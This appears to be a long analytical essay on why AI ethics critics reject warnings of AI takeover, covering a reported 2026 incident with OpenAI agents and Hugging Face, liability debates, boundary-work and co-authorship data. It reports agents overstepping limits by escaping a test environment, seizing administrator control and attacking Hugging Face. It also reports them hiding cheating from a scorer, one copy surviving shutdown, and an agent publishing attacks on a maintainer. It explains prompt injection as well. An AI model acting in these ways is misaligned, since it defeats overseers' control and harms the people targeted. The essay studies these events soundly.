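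We can't learn much about AI ethics critics from either sample. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell objected that an earlier survey of AI researchers had left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Field's survey has the same gap because it relies on NeurIPS authors. Like the critics, those of his respondents who dismissed the risk also tended to doubt particular steps, such as whether an AI would have goals or resist being switched off. They may have been judging the path to harm, or they may have rejected the conclusion first and then looked for a step to deny. We can't tell which came first from a survey taken at one moment.

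## Does the line depend on whether a human or a machine is said to act?

After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, Yoshua Bengio wrote on LinkedIn that AI agents are willing to cheat and deceive in pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Researchers had seen this in tests for months, and he called the real case a wake-up call. Virginia Dignum replied that it was a "category error" to call the agent reckless when a company had built it and failed to contain it, The Indian Express reported. Neither doubted that the break-in was serious, but they disagreed about whether to attribute it to the agent or the company.

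That kind of disagreement could explain where critics draw the line. Perhaps they accept a future harm when the culprit is a general, a company or a criminal, and reject it when the culprit is a machine. A columnist comes close to stating this as a rule in TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*. The columnist accepts that autonomous weapons, or weapons of mass destruction that AI helps to design, could end humanity, because there "the issue is humans". But the columnist argues that AI can't decide anything, including to wipe us out, because it "lacks a mind". Dignum makes a similar point in the title of a September piece on her essay site, *Thinking in Public*: "No, AI will not kill us all. But handing companies control without accountability might."

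### How well does the rule predict what critics accept?

The rule works for surveillance, where police and companies do the watching, and for takeover, where the machine does everything. It works less well for autonomous weapons. A commander launches the weapon, but campaigners object to delegating "life and death decisions" to a machine, which implies that the machine decides. They can answer that they use "decisions" loosely, but Bengio can give the same answer about his own wording.

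The line doesn't always fall between human and machine action. Khlaaf and her co-authors called the danger of biological weapons hypothetical, even though the attacker would be human. The Noema writers accept that nuclear launch software could kill millions through a fault that nobody wanted.

A better version of the rule is that critics accept that machines could cause harm by malfunctioning but not by rebelling. A faulty launch system has makers to blame, just as a faulty brake does. This version also accounts for Gebru's reference to "faulty, unreliable systems" after the break-ins. But it means the critics are objecting to a description, so they could accept or reject the same event depending on who describes it.

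### Why critics won't blame the machine

Their reason is largely moral, since saying that the system decided excuses the people who built and deployed it. Dignum writes that an artifact has no purposes apart from the specification, incentives and tests that its developers chose. When a system deceives people, she takes this as evidence about the developer's testing, its release rules and its safety case, which is its argument that the system is safe enough. In her view, a company that calls such incidents an unavoidable side effect of the race to build better AI is presenting a business decision as a "technical fatality".

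*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the official investigations. By early November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident. Nguyen and her co-authors fear that investigators who start by asking why the model behaved as it did will end up making OpenAI's defence for it. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable.

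Nguyen and colleagues support this with decisions OpenAI made over 64 days. On 26 May an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet against the rules and did not shut them down. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July another alert revealed that agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal tool. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face. They also find it telling that the company fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

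This is a strong case for negligence, but it gives less support to their claim that there is no evidence the agents were uncontrollable. OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July and found a last copy still running on 29 July. A more competent company might have found it in an hour, but we can't tell from the dates alone.

Olson makes the moral argument in her column: "The danger is real, but the failures were human." She borrows the critic Steven Poole's word "unspeak" for terms that smuggle in an argument, such as "collateral damage" for dead civilians. Her list includes "lab", which makes a company raising billions of dollars sound like an institution of pure science. Her complaint there is about which people escape scrutiny, not whether machines have minds.

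One critic, writing in the American political newsletter The Contrarian, calls superintelligent AI the "ultimate accountability sink". The economist Dan Davies coined "accountability sink" for an arrangement that absorbs blame until nobody in particular has to answer, as when an airline clerk apologises for a policy she didn't write and can't change. On this argument, a superintelligence can absorb blame before anyone has built one, because discussing what it might decide takes time away from examining what its makers are choosing now. The critic compares OpenAI to somebody who aims a weapon, takes off the safety lock and pulls the trigger. OpenAI did take off the safety lock, but the comparison is wrong about the aiming, because nobody there pointed the agents at Hugging Face.

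Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the code library Matplotlib, rejected a contribution from an AI agent. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* reports that the person responsible for the agent contacted him anonymously and said it had acted on its own, with little oversight. The article, by a bioethicist, calls this kind of explanation "responsibility laundering". The explanation may well be true, but it doesn't excuse anyone, because somebody gave the agent the means to publish and then left it alone.

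### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about "rogue" AI tend to mix three claims:

1. The system has no mind.
2. The people who built and deployed it are responsible for what it does.
3. It can't do harm that they didn't intend.

In the Matplotlib case, the first two claims are plausible and the third is false, if the agent's owner was telling the truth. Few critics state the third claim outright, but some remarks could be taken to imply it. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in AP's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026) that OpenAI's agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", and that they communicated because their training rewarded them for it. OpenAI describes the same actions as "misaligned" with the goals of the tasks it had set. Both can be right, because training can reward behavior that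 the developer doesn't want, just as parents who give in to tantrums train a child to have them.

Fernández-Macías (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own ends, and he thinks the AI agents in the incident lacked it. They broke out of their test environment to serve an assigned goal better, and they spent some of their effort hiding their cheating from a scorer that did not exist. He calls this obedience rather than rebellion, and he concludes that whoever sets the goals is accountable. His description seems accurate, but it isn't reassuring, because Bostrom's paperclip machine is also obedient, and safety researchers' concerns about it have never depended on its rebelling.

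The critics' own best evidence also contradicts the third claim. Nobody who wrote or sold face recognition software intended Detroit's police to arrest Robert Williams. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from CSET at Georgetown University, sorts AI harms into six kinds, and the third claim would rule out the three that are unintentional: failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and harm from fitting a system into a particular setting.

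### The Morris worm

Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, makes the point with a program from 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. According to Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, he only wanted to gauge the size of the network. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Since administrators might set their machines to falsely report one, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the copies would run this check. Within a day the worm had reached some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, and many collapsed under the load. Morris thought about releasing a second worm to stop the first, then realised he had lost control of the situation.

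Nobody thinks the worm had a mind or that its author should have gone unpunished. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without permission but not that he meant to damage them.

The comparison has two limits. First, agents are harder to predict than the worm, though this doesn't mean they have minds. Anybody who read the worm's code could find the mistake, but OpenAI's agents looked for new routes and passed on what they found, and no engineer can read through a language model to see what it will try next. Second, the worm gained no power and its victims were rid of it within days, so it is an example of losing control but far from a takeover.

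Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, thinks people could lose control of AI systems for longer than OpenAI did in July. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), he says OpenAI's agents were rogue "in some sense", as a program is when it wrecks your files before you can kill it. He believes old viruses still survive on hardware that nobody has retired, and that AI systems could build programs that persist in the same way. He calls the result "uncontrolled, unstoppable". That is too strong for July's agents, which OpenAI eventually stopped. Dietterich also says that a company can stop agents that depend on its language model by cutting off their access. But agents have no verified identity, so the company may not know which ones to cut off.

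This safeguard also depends on the model staying on the company's servers. Azhar expects that within a year or two the abilities behind the Hugging Face attack will cost a tenth as much, and might run on any device. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, says that an agent could next find ways to run on outside computers, pay for them or hide there, and then "they can't unplug you". Nobody has reported an agent doing this, and Aguirre campaigns on the subject. Still, his scenario doesn't depend on anything Dignum denies, since a program can copy itself to another computer without wanting anything.

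### Does human language help us predict machines?

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) defends the language that critics dislike. He argues that we predict agents' behaviour better if we treat them as human-like than if we call them stochastic parrots. During the attack, some agents planned and others carried out the plans, some refused to cooperate, and some gave up their own chances for the group. People who think of agents as mere programs need a new theory for each of these behaviours, he says. He adds that we already say Amazon "wants" something without believing that a company has feelings.

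He is right that such language can be useful, but it also leads to false predictions. In a group of 1,200 people, somebody would surely have reported the attack, but none of the agents did. The comparison with Amazon also leaves out the fact that you can sue Amazon, which matters most to the critics.

### Critics who fear agents without giving them minds

In February 2025, seventeen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, four people who worked there published a warning about systems of that kind, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They define an AI agent as software that can make plans to suit its situation in an unpredictable environment. Because such agents are "not known to have mental states", they write about autonomy and avoid claims about agency. They rank systems by how much control people have given up. The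 table applies their five levels to an imaginary shop that uses a language model to deal with customers' emails.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything | It summarises each email for the staff |
| Router | Which of two paths the program takes | How each path works | It sends an email to complaints or to sales |
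| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details | Which tools can be used | It looks up an order and picks the order number |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to go on | Which functions exist | It checks the order and the stock, then issues a refund |
| Fully autonomous agent | What code to write and run | Nothing, unless someone sets limits from outside | It writes a new program that changes how refunds work |

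Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, listed the values at stake, and asked what happens to each value as autonomy rises. For some values, such as efficiency, the benefits and risks grow together. A more autonomous agent saves more time, but it can also make errors that take longer to fix. For safety, security and privacy, they concluded that more autonomy mainly means more risk. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers choose what code the agent can run, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth, the agent can write code that opens a breach no developer foresaw.

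They also warn that steps that look safe individually could combine into something harmful, and compare this to the paperclip story. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked other warning systems and found the error.

Mitchell criticised the pause letter's priorities in 2023, but by 2025 she was describing a danger in which a machine does the damage even if nobody intends it. She conceded nothing about digital minds. Her paper is the best evidence against the idea that critics reject a harm whenever a machine is said to act.

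The paper relies on a reading of claims about agents, though, and doesn't count how often systems at each level cause harm. Its finding of "no clear benefit" from full autonomy looks odd now that many programmers use agents that write and run their own code. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that they object only to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints". But OpenAI had also set constraints that it thought would hold. The levels also don't account for what a system can access. A multi-step agent with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a fully autonomous one on a computer with no network connection.

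Whittaker's warnings are mostly about how much access AI agents have. She told Fortune in late 2025 that agents were an "existential threat" to secure messaging apps, meaning a threat to the apps' survival. Nolan (2025) explains in *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat* that an attacker can hide instructions on a website and trick a visiting agent into obeying them, a method known as prompt injection. Encryption protects a message on its way between two phones, but an agent with deep access to a phone can read it there in plain text. "If you give a system like that root access permissions, it can be hijacked," Whittaker said in Bloomberg's *AI Agents ‘Perilous’ for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026).

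Clubic's *La cheffe de Signal refuse de parler aux chatbots* reports on a June 2026 interview in which the head of Signal said that chatbots are neither friends nor conscious beings. In the same interview, she was asked about a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, that the company's Copilot assistant might soon do your Christmas shopping by following the family group chat. She said the access this requires would amount to a back door into Signal.

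That November, Signal began blocking assistants such as Google's Gemini and Apple's Siri from taking screenshots of conversations, as SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) reports. In *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, Klosowski (2026) welcomed the block on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as a useful barrier that users get by default. The block works equally well whether or not Siri has a mind. Signal admits that it still lacks robust tools against agents, particularly on Apple's computers.

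Whittaker's case has a clearer human culprit than Mitchell's, because a thief or a spy agency usually does the hijacking. She also blames executives who rush agents past their own security teams to reassure investors. But an assistant that uploads your messages to a company's server can expose them without any attacker.

### Liability, testing and alignment research

Dignum thinks the remedy for an incident depends on how people describe it. If they say the model "wants" or "chooses", the main remedy is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. If they say a company made a mistake, the remedies are compulsory testing before release, incident reports, liability for foreseeable harm, and conditions a company must meet before it releases autonomous abilities. According to The Indian Express, she doesn't want anyone to pursue alignment research without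 enforcing these measures, so she could support both.

People who talk about rogue or misaligned systems often want the same rules as she does. The consumer group Public Citizen refers to a "rogue OpenAI model" in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, a statement that rejects voluntary industry promises. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by policy researchers at IAPS, blames "gaps in alignment and control" and objects that no federal rule requires companies to report on internal models or incidents. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also worry about controlling capable systems, and CNAS (2026) warns that companies may not report even the incidents they notice.

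The descriptions do conflict in court. A negligence case usually depends on whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm, so a company that calls its agents' behaviour "unprecedented", as OpenAI did, is already preparing a defence. That gives critics a good practical reason to resist the word "rogue".

Critics who admit that agents can do what nobody intended may, however, have a stronger case against the companies. American courts have long made people who use explosives pay for the damage however careful they were, because no amount of care makes blasting safe. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro wants the law to treat advanced AI similarly. Under such a rule, a company would gain nothing by saying that its agent surprised everybody, since such surprises are the reason for the rule. Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen made a similar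 point to AIhub. She compared OpenAI to someone who brings an untrainable dog to a playground on a weak leash and, after it bites a child, pleads that the dog is so wild, which is a worse excuse the wilder the dog is.

Because a company can't pay more than it owns, the threat of damages does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. Porcaro grants that his proposal won't calm fears about existential risk. For harms on that scale, the duty to test before release matters more. But good tests require knowing how an agent might get round its limits, and finding that out is a large part of what alignment researchers do.

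## Does the line follow which camp a warning comes from?

The remaining explanation is that AI ethics critics judge a warning by the camp it comes from. If so, we would expect them to judge the same claim differently depending on which camp makes it, and we would expect few people to move between their camp and the AI safety camp.

### How Edinburgh's anatomists got rid of phrenology

Sociologists use the term "boundary-work" for the way experts keep rivals out of their field. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, noticed that philosophers had never agreed on what separates science from everything else, yet journal editors and school administrators draw the line every day. He applied the term to one way of drawing it, in which scientists choose certain features of science, such as its use of experiments, and describe them to the public in a way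 that excludes a competitor.

One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, a physicist in Victorian London who wanted more money and teaching posts for scientists. When arguing against the clergy, Tyndall presented science as practical and based on observation. He backed a proposal to test prayer by having the nation pray for the patients of one hospital and comparing death rates before and after. When arguing against engineers, who had built steam engines without much help from scientists, he presented science as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Tyndall stressed whichever side of science helped him at the time, but Gieryn doesn't accuse him of bad faith, because science really is both practical and theoretical.

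The closest parallel to the AI dispute is phrenology, the belief that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain and that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, the public regarded the phrenologist George Combe as a scientist until the city's anatomists attacked his reputation. Critics of extinction warnings have made complaints similar to the anatomists'.

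| The anatomists on phrenology | Critics on extinction warnings |
|---|---|
| Religious and political aims corrupted its judgement | The "Stochastic Parrots" authors called longtermism a dangerous ideology |
| Its theories were too vague to test | Bender and Hanna say that figures for p(doom) rest on fantasy |
| It appealed to the public over the heads of experts | Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate |

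The philosopher William Hamilton found that one part of the brain was no larger in men, although Combe had claimed it was. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. When Hamilton asked him to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology, Combe said that the experts had already shown their contempt for it and couldn't judge it fairly. He compared himself to Galileo. The university refused him a professorship, and he never managed to form a phrenology section in Britain's main scientific association.

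Gieryn says a profession is likely to do boundary-work when it wants to move into another's territory, drive out rivals with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur", or avoid outside control by blaming somebody else. "Science fiction" and Bender's phrase "unscientific nonsense" work much like "pseudo". Gieryn adds that specialties within science probably use boundary-work against each other too. AI ethics critics and AI safety researchers fit that description, since they compete for the attention of the same regulators, journalists and foundations.

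But the anatomists who opposed phrenology had jobs to protect and were also right that bumps on the skull don't reveal character. A label can be accurate even if it helps the people who use it. Physiologists later adopted some phrenological ideas but never accepted Combe as one of their own. Something similar may be happening with AI agents. Critics accept that the break-ins happened but describe them as product faults or containment failures, and apart from Klonick, few credit safety researchers with predicting them.

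### Google and the donors

Part of the history of distrust between the camps took place at Google. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw "Stochastic Parrots" or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She asked for an explanation and said that without one she would agree on a date to leave. Google ended her employment at once and said it was accepting her resignation, but she says the company fired her. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest. A few months later, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who is listed on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company.

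When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, journalists treated him as a man of conscience. Whittaker complained that he hadn't stood up for Gebru and Mitchell while they were taking the risks. Critics understandably resented his remark that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own, since he had worked for the company that pushed her out.

Critics also distrust the safety researchers' funding. Much of it comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and put up $55 million to start CSET, the centre at Georgetown University that Helen Toner now runs. Sam Bankman-Fried, another donor, invested about $500 million in Anthropic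 before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. Later that month, Gebru argued in Wired that effective altruists were promoting a dangerous kind of "AI safety" and helping to fund the race to build more powerful systems.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, examines how donors' priorities turn into a field. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues trace how three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) brought several communities together, and describe four ways people spread these ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Other fields have most of these too, but an outsider could worry that a newcomer may get the reading list, the job and the audience from people who already agree with each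 other.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, written from closer to the field, says that researchers who worry about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. University researchers, for example, have to persuade reviewers who don't share their assumptions.

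Some evidence suggests that the donors don't fund only alarming views about AI. In 2023, Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on how AI might develop and how dangerous it might be. The two top prizes, of $50,000 each, went to essays that challenged common arguments for expecting transformative AI soon or a sudden loss of control. But a prize for a sceptical essay is a much smaller commitment than paying salaries for years.

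### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and Torres turned this distrust into a theory. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists.

| Movement | What its supporters broadly believe |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to improve human bodies and minds |
| Extropianism | Humanity should keep expanding its lifespan, intelligence and freedom without limit |
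| Singularitarianism | Machines smarter than people are coming, and we should bring them about safely |
| Cosmism | Humans or their successors should merge with technology and spread through space |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason much better, a project that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
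| Longtermism | The interests of the many people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily now |

In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres set out to explain why companies are trying to build AGI. Their argument is mostly historical. In the 20th century, British and American eugenicists tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Gebru and Torres see AGI as a new version of the eugenicists' hope, in which technology produces superior beings and a utopia for them to live in. On their account, executives who promise utopia and researchers who warn of extinction belong to the same camp, because both expect AGI to decide humanity's future.

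In January 2023, the comparison with eugenics became easier to believe when Nick Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The email is a good reason to read his work on human enhancement critically, but it is irrelevant to whether an AI agent will resist being switched off.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label tells us anything. It explains people's aims poorly. MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded, wants governments to halt advanced AI, while other people under the same label want to build it as fast as possible. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report that people inside and outside the safety camp object that TESCREAL conflates distinct ideas. They also say that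 studying AI catastrophes is legitimate, whatever one thinks of the other views of those who started doing so.

The fear is also older than most of the movements on the list. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warning that machines come closer to dominance as they become more capable. Several people who now warn about AI, including Hinton and Bengio, became known for their work in machine learning, not through any of the seven movements.

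Torres fits least well with the idea that beliefs follow camps. Torres was a longtermist before becoming one of the movement's harshest critics, yet still thinks a superintelligence could well kill everyone. The TESCREAL critique is therefore compatible with taking extinction seriously. It offers an explanation of why rich people want to build AGI but includes little about what would happen if they succeeded.

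### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide. They began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language technology, and AI ethics or safety. They kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking", and had a language model remove the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed.

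The study mapped collaboration by linking co-authors among the 4,564 people with at least two papers. It reports that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a camp. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving safety researchers and 68.2% for those involving ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than either camp's because a link between the camps lowers both camps' figures but counts only once in the total. For every 100 links between safety researchers, the percentages imply about 77 between ethics researchers and 36 between the two camps, and 177 out of 213 is 83.1%. This calculation exactly matches the overall figure if we ignore every link to a mixed author. But mixed authors make up 51% of the network, so the overall figure seems to describe only the half who had never published on both subjects. Their preference for their own camp is strong, since random pairing would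 keep only about half of the links within a camp.

Roytburg and Miller also asked who connects the camps. They counted the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers, and compared the results with the same network with everybody's labels shuffled at random.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
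| Shortest chains that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

They conclude that contact between the camps depends on a few critical brokers. But the shuffled network depends on them nearly as much, so most of the effect comes from a few people in AI writing papers with almost everybody. The last row is better evidence of a real but modest gap.

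Specialists tend to write papers with others in their own field, so some separation would occur even without hostility. Co-authorship figures for two other neighbouring fields would help show how much of the gap comes from hostility. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't show whether people read each other's work. It also doesn't show what researchers think about extinction, and several of the best-known critics make their case mainly in books, essays and interviews.

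Bristow and colleagues describe AI ethics and alignment as two groups with separate roots, although the divide has been called a "schism", which suggests a single community that split. Work on AI ethics grew out of research on biased algorithms, critical theory and the social study of technology, while work on alignment goes back to mid-20th-century problems of controlling machines. In many cases the groups have hardly dealt with each other, which would explain much of their talking past one another.

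Bristow and colleagues also think the two camps are largely stereotypes. People disagree about whether anyone can quantify intelligence, how much choice we have over where technology goes, and whether companies gain from talk of extinction, but their answers don't divide neatly into two camps. Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting people into two teams leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for a claim carries weight because their own side is expected to oppose it. The high share of mixed authors supports their view of the camps, at least among researchers who publish regularly.

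### "Denialism"

Safety researchers also try to mark opposing views as unscientific. Roman Yampolskiy, one of the most pessimistic of them, classifies his opponents in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of their objections. He borrows terms from the climate debate and defines "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". He also compares industry researchers who play down the danger to tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe.

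He then explains who is qualified to speak. Under "Non-Experts" he complains that people listen to professional atheists, web developers and psychologists. Under "Wrong Experts" he says that most AI researchers aren't experts on AI safety, just as someone who knows all about cement isn't an expert on where to put the emergency exits. Hamilton made the same argument when he said there was no point in submitting phrenology to an ignorant public.

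The analogy with cement is fair up to a point, but it makes the consensus circular, because people who think the risk negligible rarely choose to spend their careers on it. Agreement among AI safety researchers that the risk is serious is therefore weak evidence. The same problem doesn't apply to climate scientists, who didn't have to believe in global warming to study the atmosphere. Yampolskiy also cites open letters as proof of a wider consensus, but one of them is the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, which people could sign without believing in an AI takeover.

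He reserves "pure denialism" for people who deny the risks of existing systems, and calls doubt about future superintelligence "skepticism" because the evidence for that danger is weaker. By his definition, AI ethics critics aren't deniers, since they have spent years documenting the risks of existing systems. Writers who now accuse these critics of denialism have dropped his distinction.

His paper also collects the names that sceptics have used for people like him, including "crypto-religious", "luddite" and "fearmongers", and for their worries, such as "Terminator-like fantasies". According to Bristow and colleagues, people in the safety camp have also dismissed the critics' concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status.

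Even the term "AI safety" can divide the camps, depending on how it is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that safety researchers and their organisations often talk as if the field were concerned above all with catastrophes from future systems. They prefer a simpler definition, on which AI safety means preventing or reducing the harms that AI causes. Work on bias or privacy would then count as AI safety, and Buolamwini would be one of the field's leading figures.

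### When a political ally gives the warning

The strongest test of whether critics judge a warning by the camp it comes from came in 2026, when progressive politicians took up warnings that critics associate with Silicon Valley. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban building superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

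Late in the year, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading companies would have to give such warnings before Congress acted. Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of extinction risk, and in the same statement called for a moratorium on data centres and an end to the "greed of the Big Tech oligarchs". He evidently sees no conflict between fearing superintelligence and opposing the companies that want to build it.

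Sanders has attacked corporate power for decades, so critics should have been more receptive to him if they mostly judged the messenger. But in May Bender and Hanna had already mocked the panel he hosted, and the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein responded on social media to the new round of warnings with "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists". She added that there is no risk of superintelligence coming. Camp could still explain Bender and Hanna's reaction if Sanders was repeating what safety researchers had told him and the two were mocking those researchers. The title of their episode, about Sanders going down a rabbit hole, fits that reading.

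Other cases fit the camp explanation less well. The "Stochastic Parrots" reply to the pause letter accepted its call for watermarking but rejected its warning about digital minds. Like the Future of Life Institute, Buolamwini supports a ban on autonomous weapons, although she credits the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose members critics find easier to trust. When Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance, critics questioned its motives but never doubted the danger. Marcus and LeCun reject the idea of an imminent AI takeover, and neither belongs to the AI ethics camp.

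Researchers in each camp take up the other's concerns more often than one would expect from the quarrel between them. Margaret Mitchell has warned about fully autonomous agents, and Dori-Hacohen and Kasirzadeh connect present harms to existential risk. None of them had to adopt the other camp's whole view of superintelligence to make these arguments.

These cases can't settle the matter, because different camps usually give different warnings. An experiment would separate the effect of the camp from the effect of the warning. In a 2003 study, Geoffrey Cohen showed American students a welfare policy and told some of them which party supported it. Among students who weren't told, liberals preferred generous policies and conservatives preferred strict ones. Students who were told tended to back whatever their own party was said to support, and they denied that the party had influenced them.

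Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on extinction headlines didn't test whether the source of a warning matters, because the articles differed in subject but were all written in the style of one newspaper. To copy Cohen's method, a researcher could show AI ethics scholars one paragraph about agents that evade shutdown, telling half of them that it came from the AI Now Institute and half that it came from Anthropic. In fairness, safety researchers should get the same test with a paragraph about biased welfare software.

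### Distrusting a source and rejecting its claim

Some distrust of a warning's source is reasonable. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 5% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and then its maker announces that it is. If the company is three times as likely to say this about a dangerous model as about a safe one, the chance rises to about 14%. If the company is equally likely to say it in both cases, because alarm attracts attention, the chance stays at 5%.

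A company's bad reputation can cancel out its warning, but the warning should lower our estimate of the danger only if the company is more likely to sound the alarm when there is nothing to fear. Some critics do suspect the companies of something like this, since they think that imaginary dangers serve as cover for real ones. But a real future danger would serve as cover just as well, so this suspicion gives no reason to lower the estimate.

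Google's treatment of Gebru is good evidence that a company may bury research that embarrasses it, so outsiders should discount its assurances about bias or safety. It is not evidence against Yudkowsky, who has never worked there. Donors' influence is a good reason not to count each paper warning of future AI risks as an independent opinion. The same caution applies to critics funded by foundations that expect them to find present harms.

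Distrust matters most when we have to take somebody's word, as with a secret test result or an expert's hunch about the odds, and much less when we can examine the reasoning. Anyone can look for a weak step in the takeover argument, whoever funded its author, and Narayanan and Kapoor have done so without relying on claims about their opponents' motives. Critics who respond to the argument by pointing to its author's ideology give us a reason to check it carefully, but they still have to show where it goes wrong.

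Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of Wang's essay in his reply, but pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should stop it. Fithian called for an immediate halt to training new frontier models, a deal with China to make the halt international, and an end to letting the industry set the terms of the debate.
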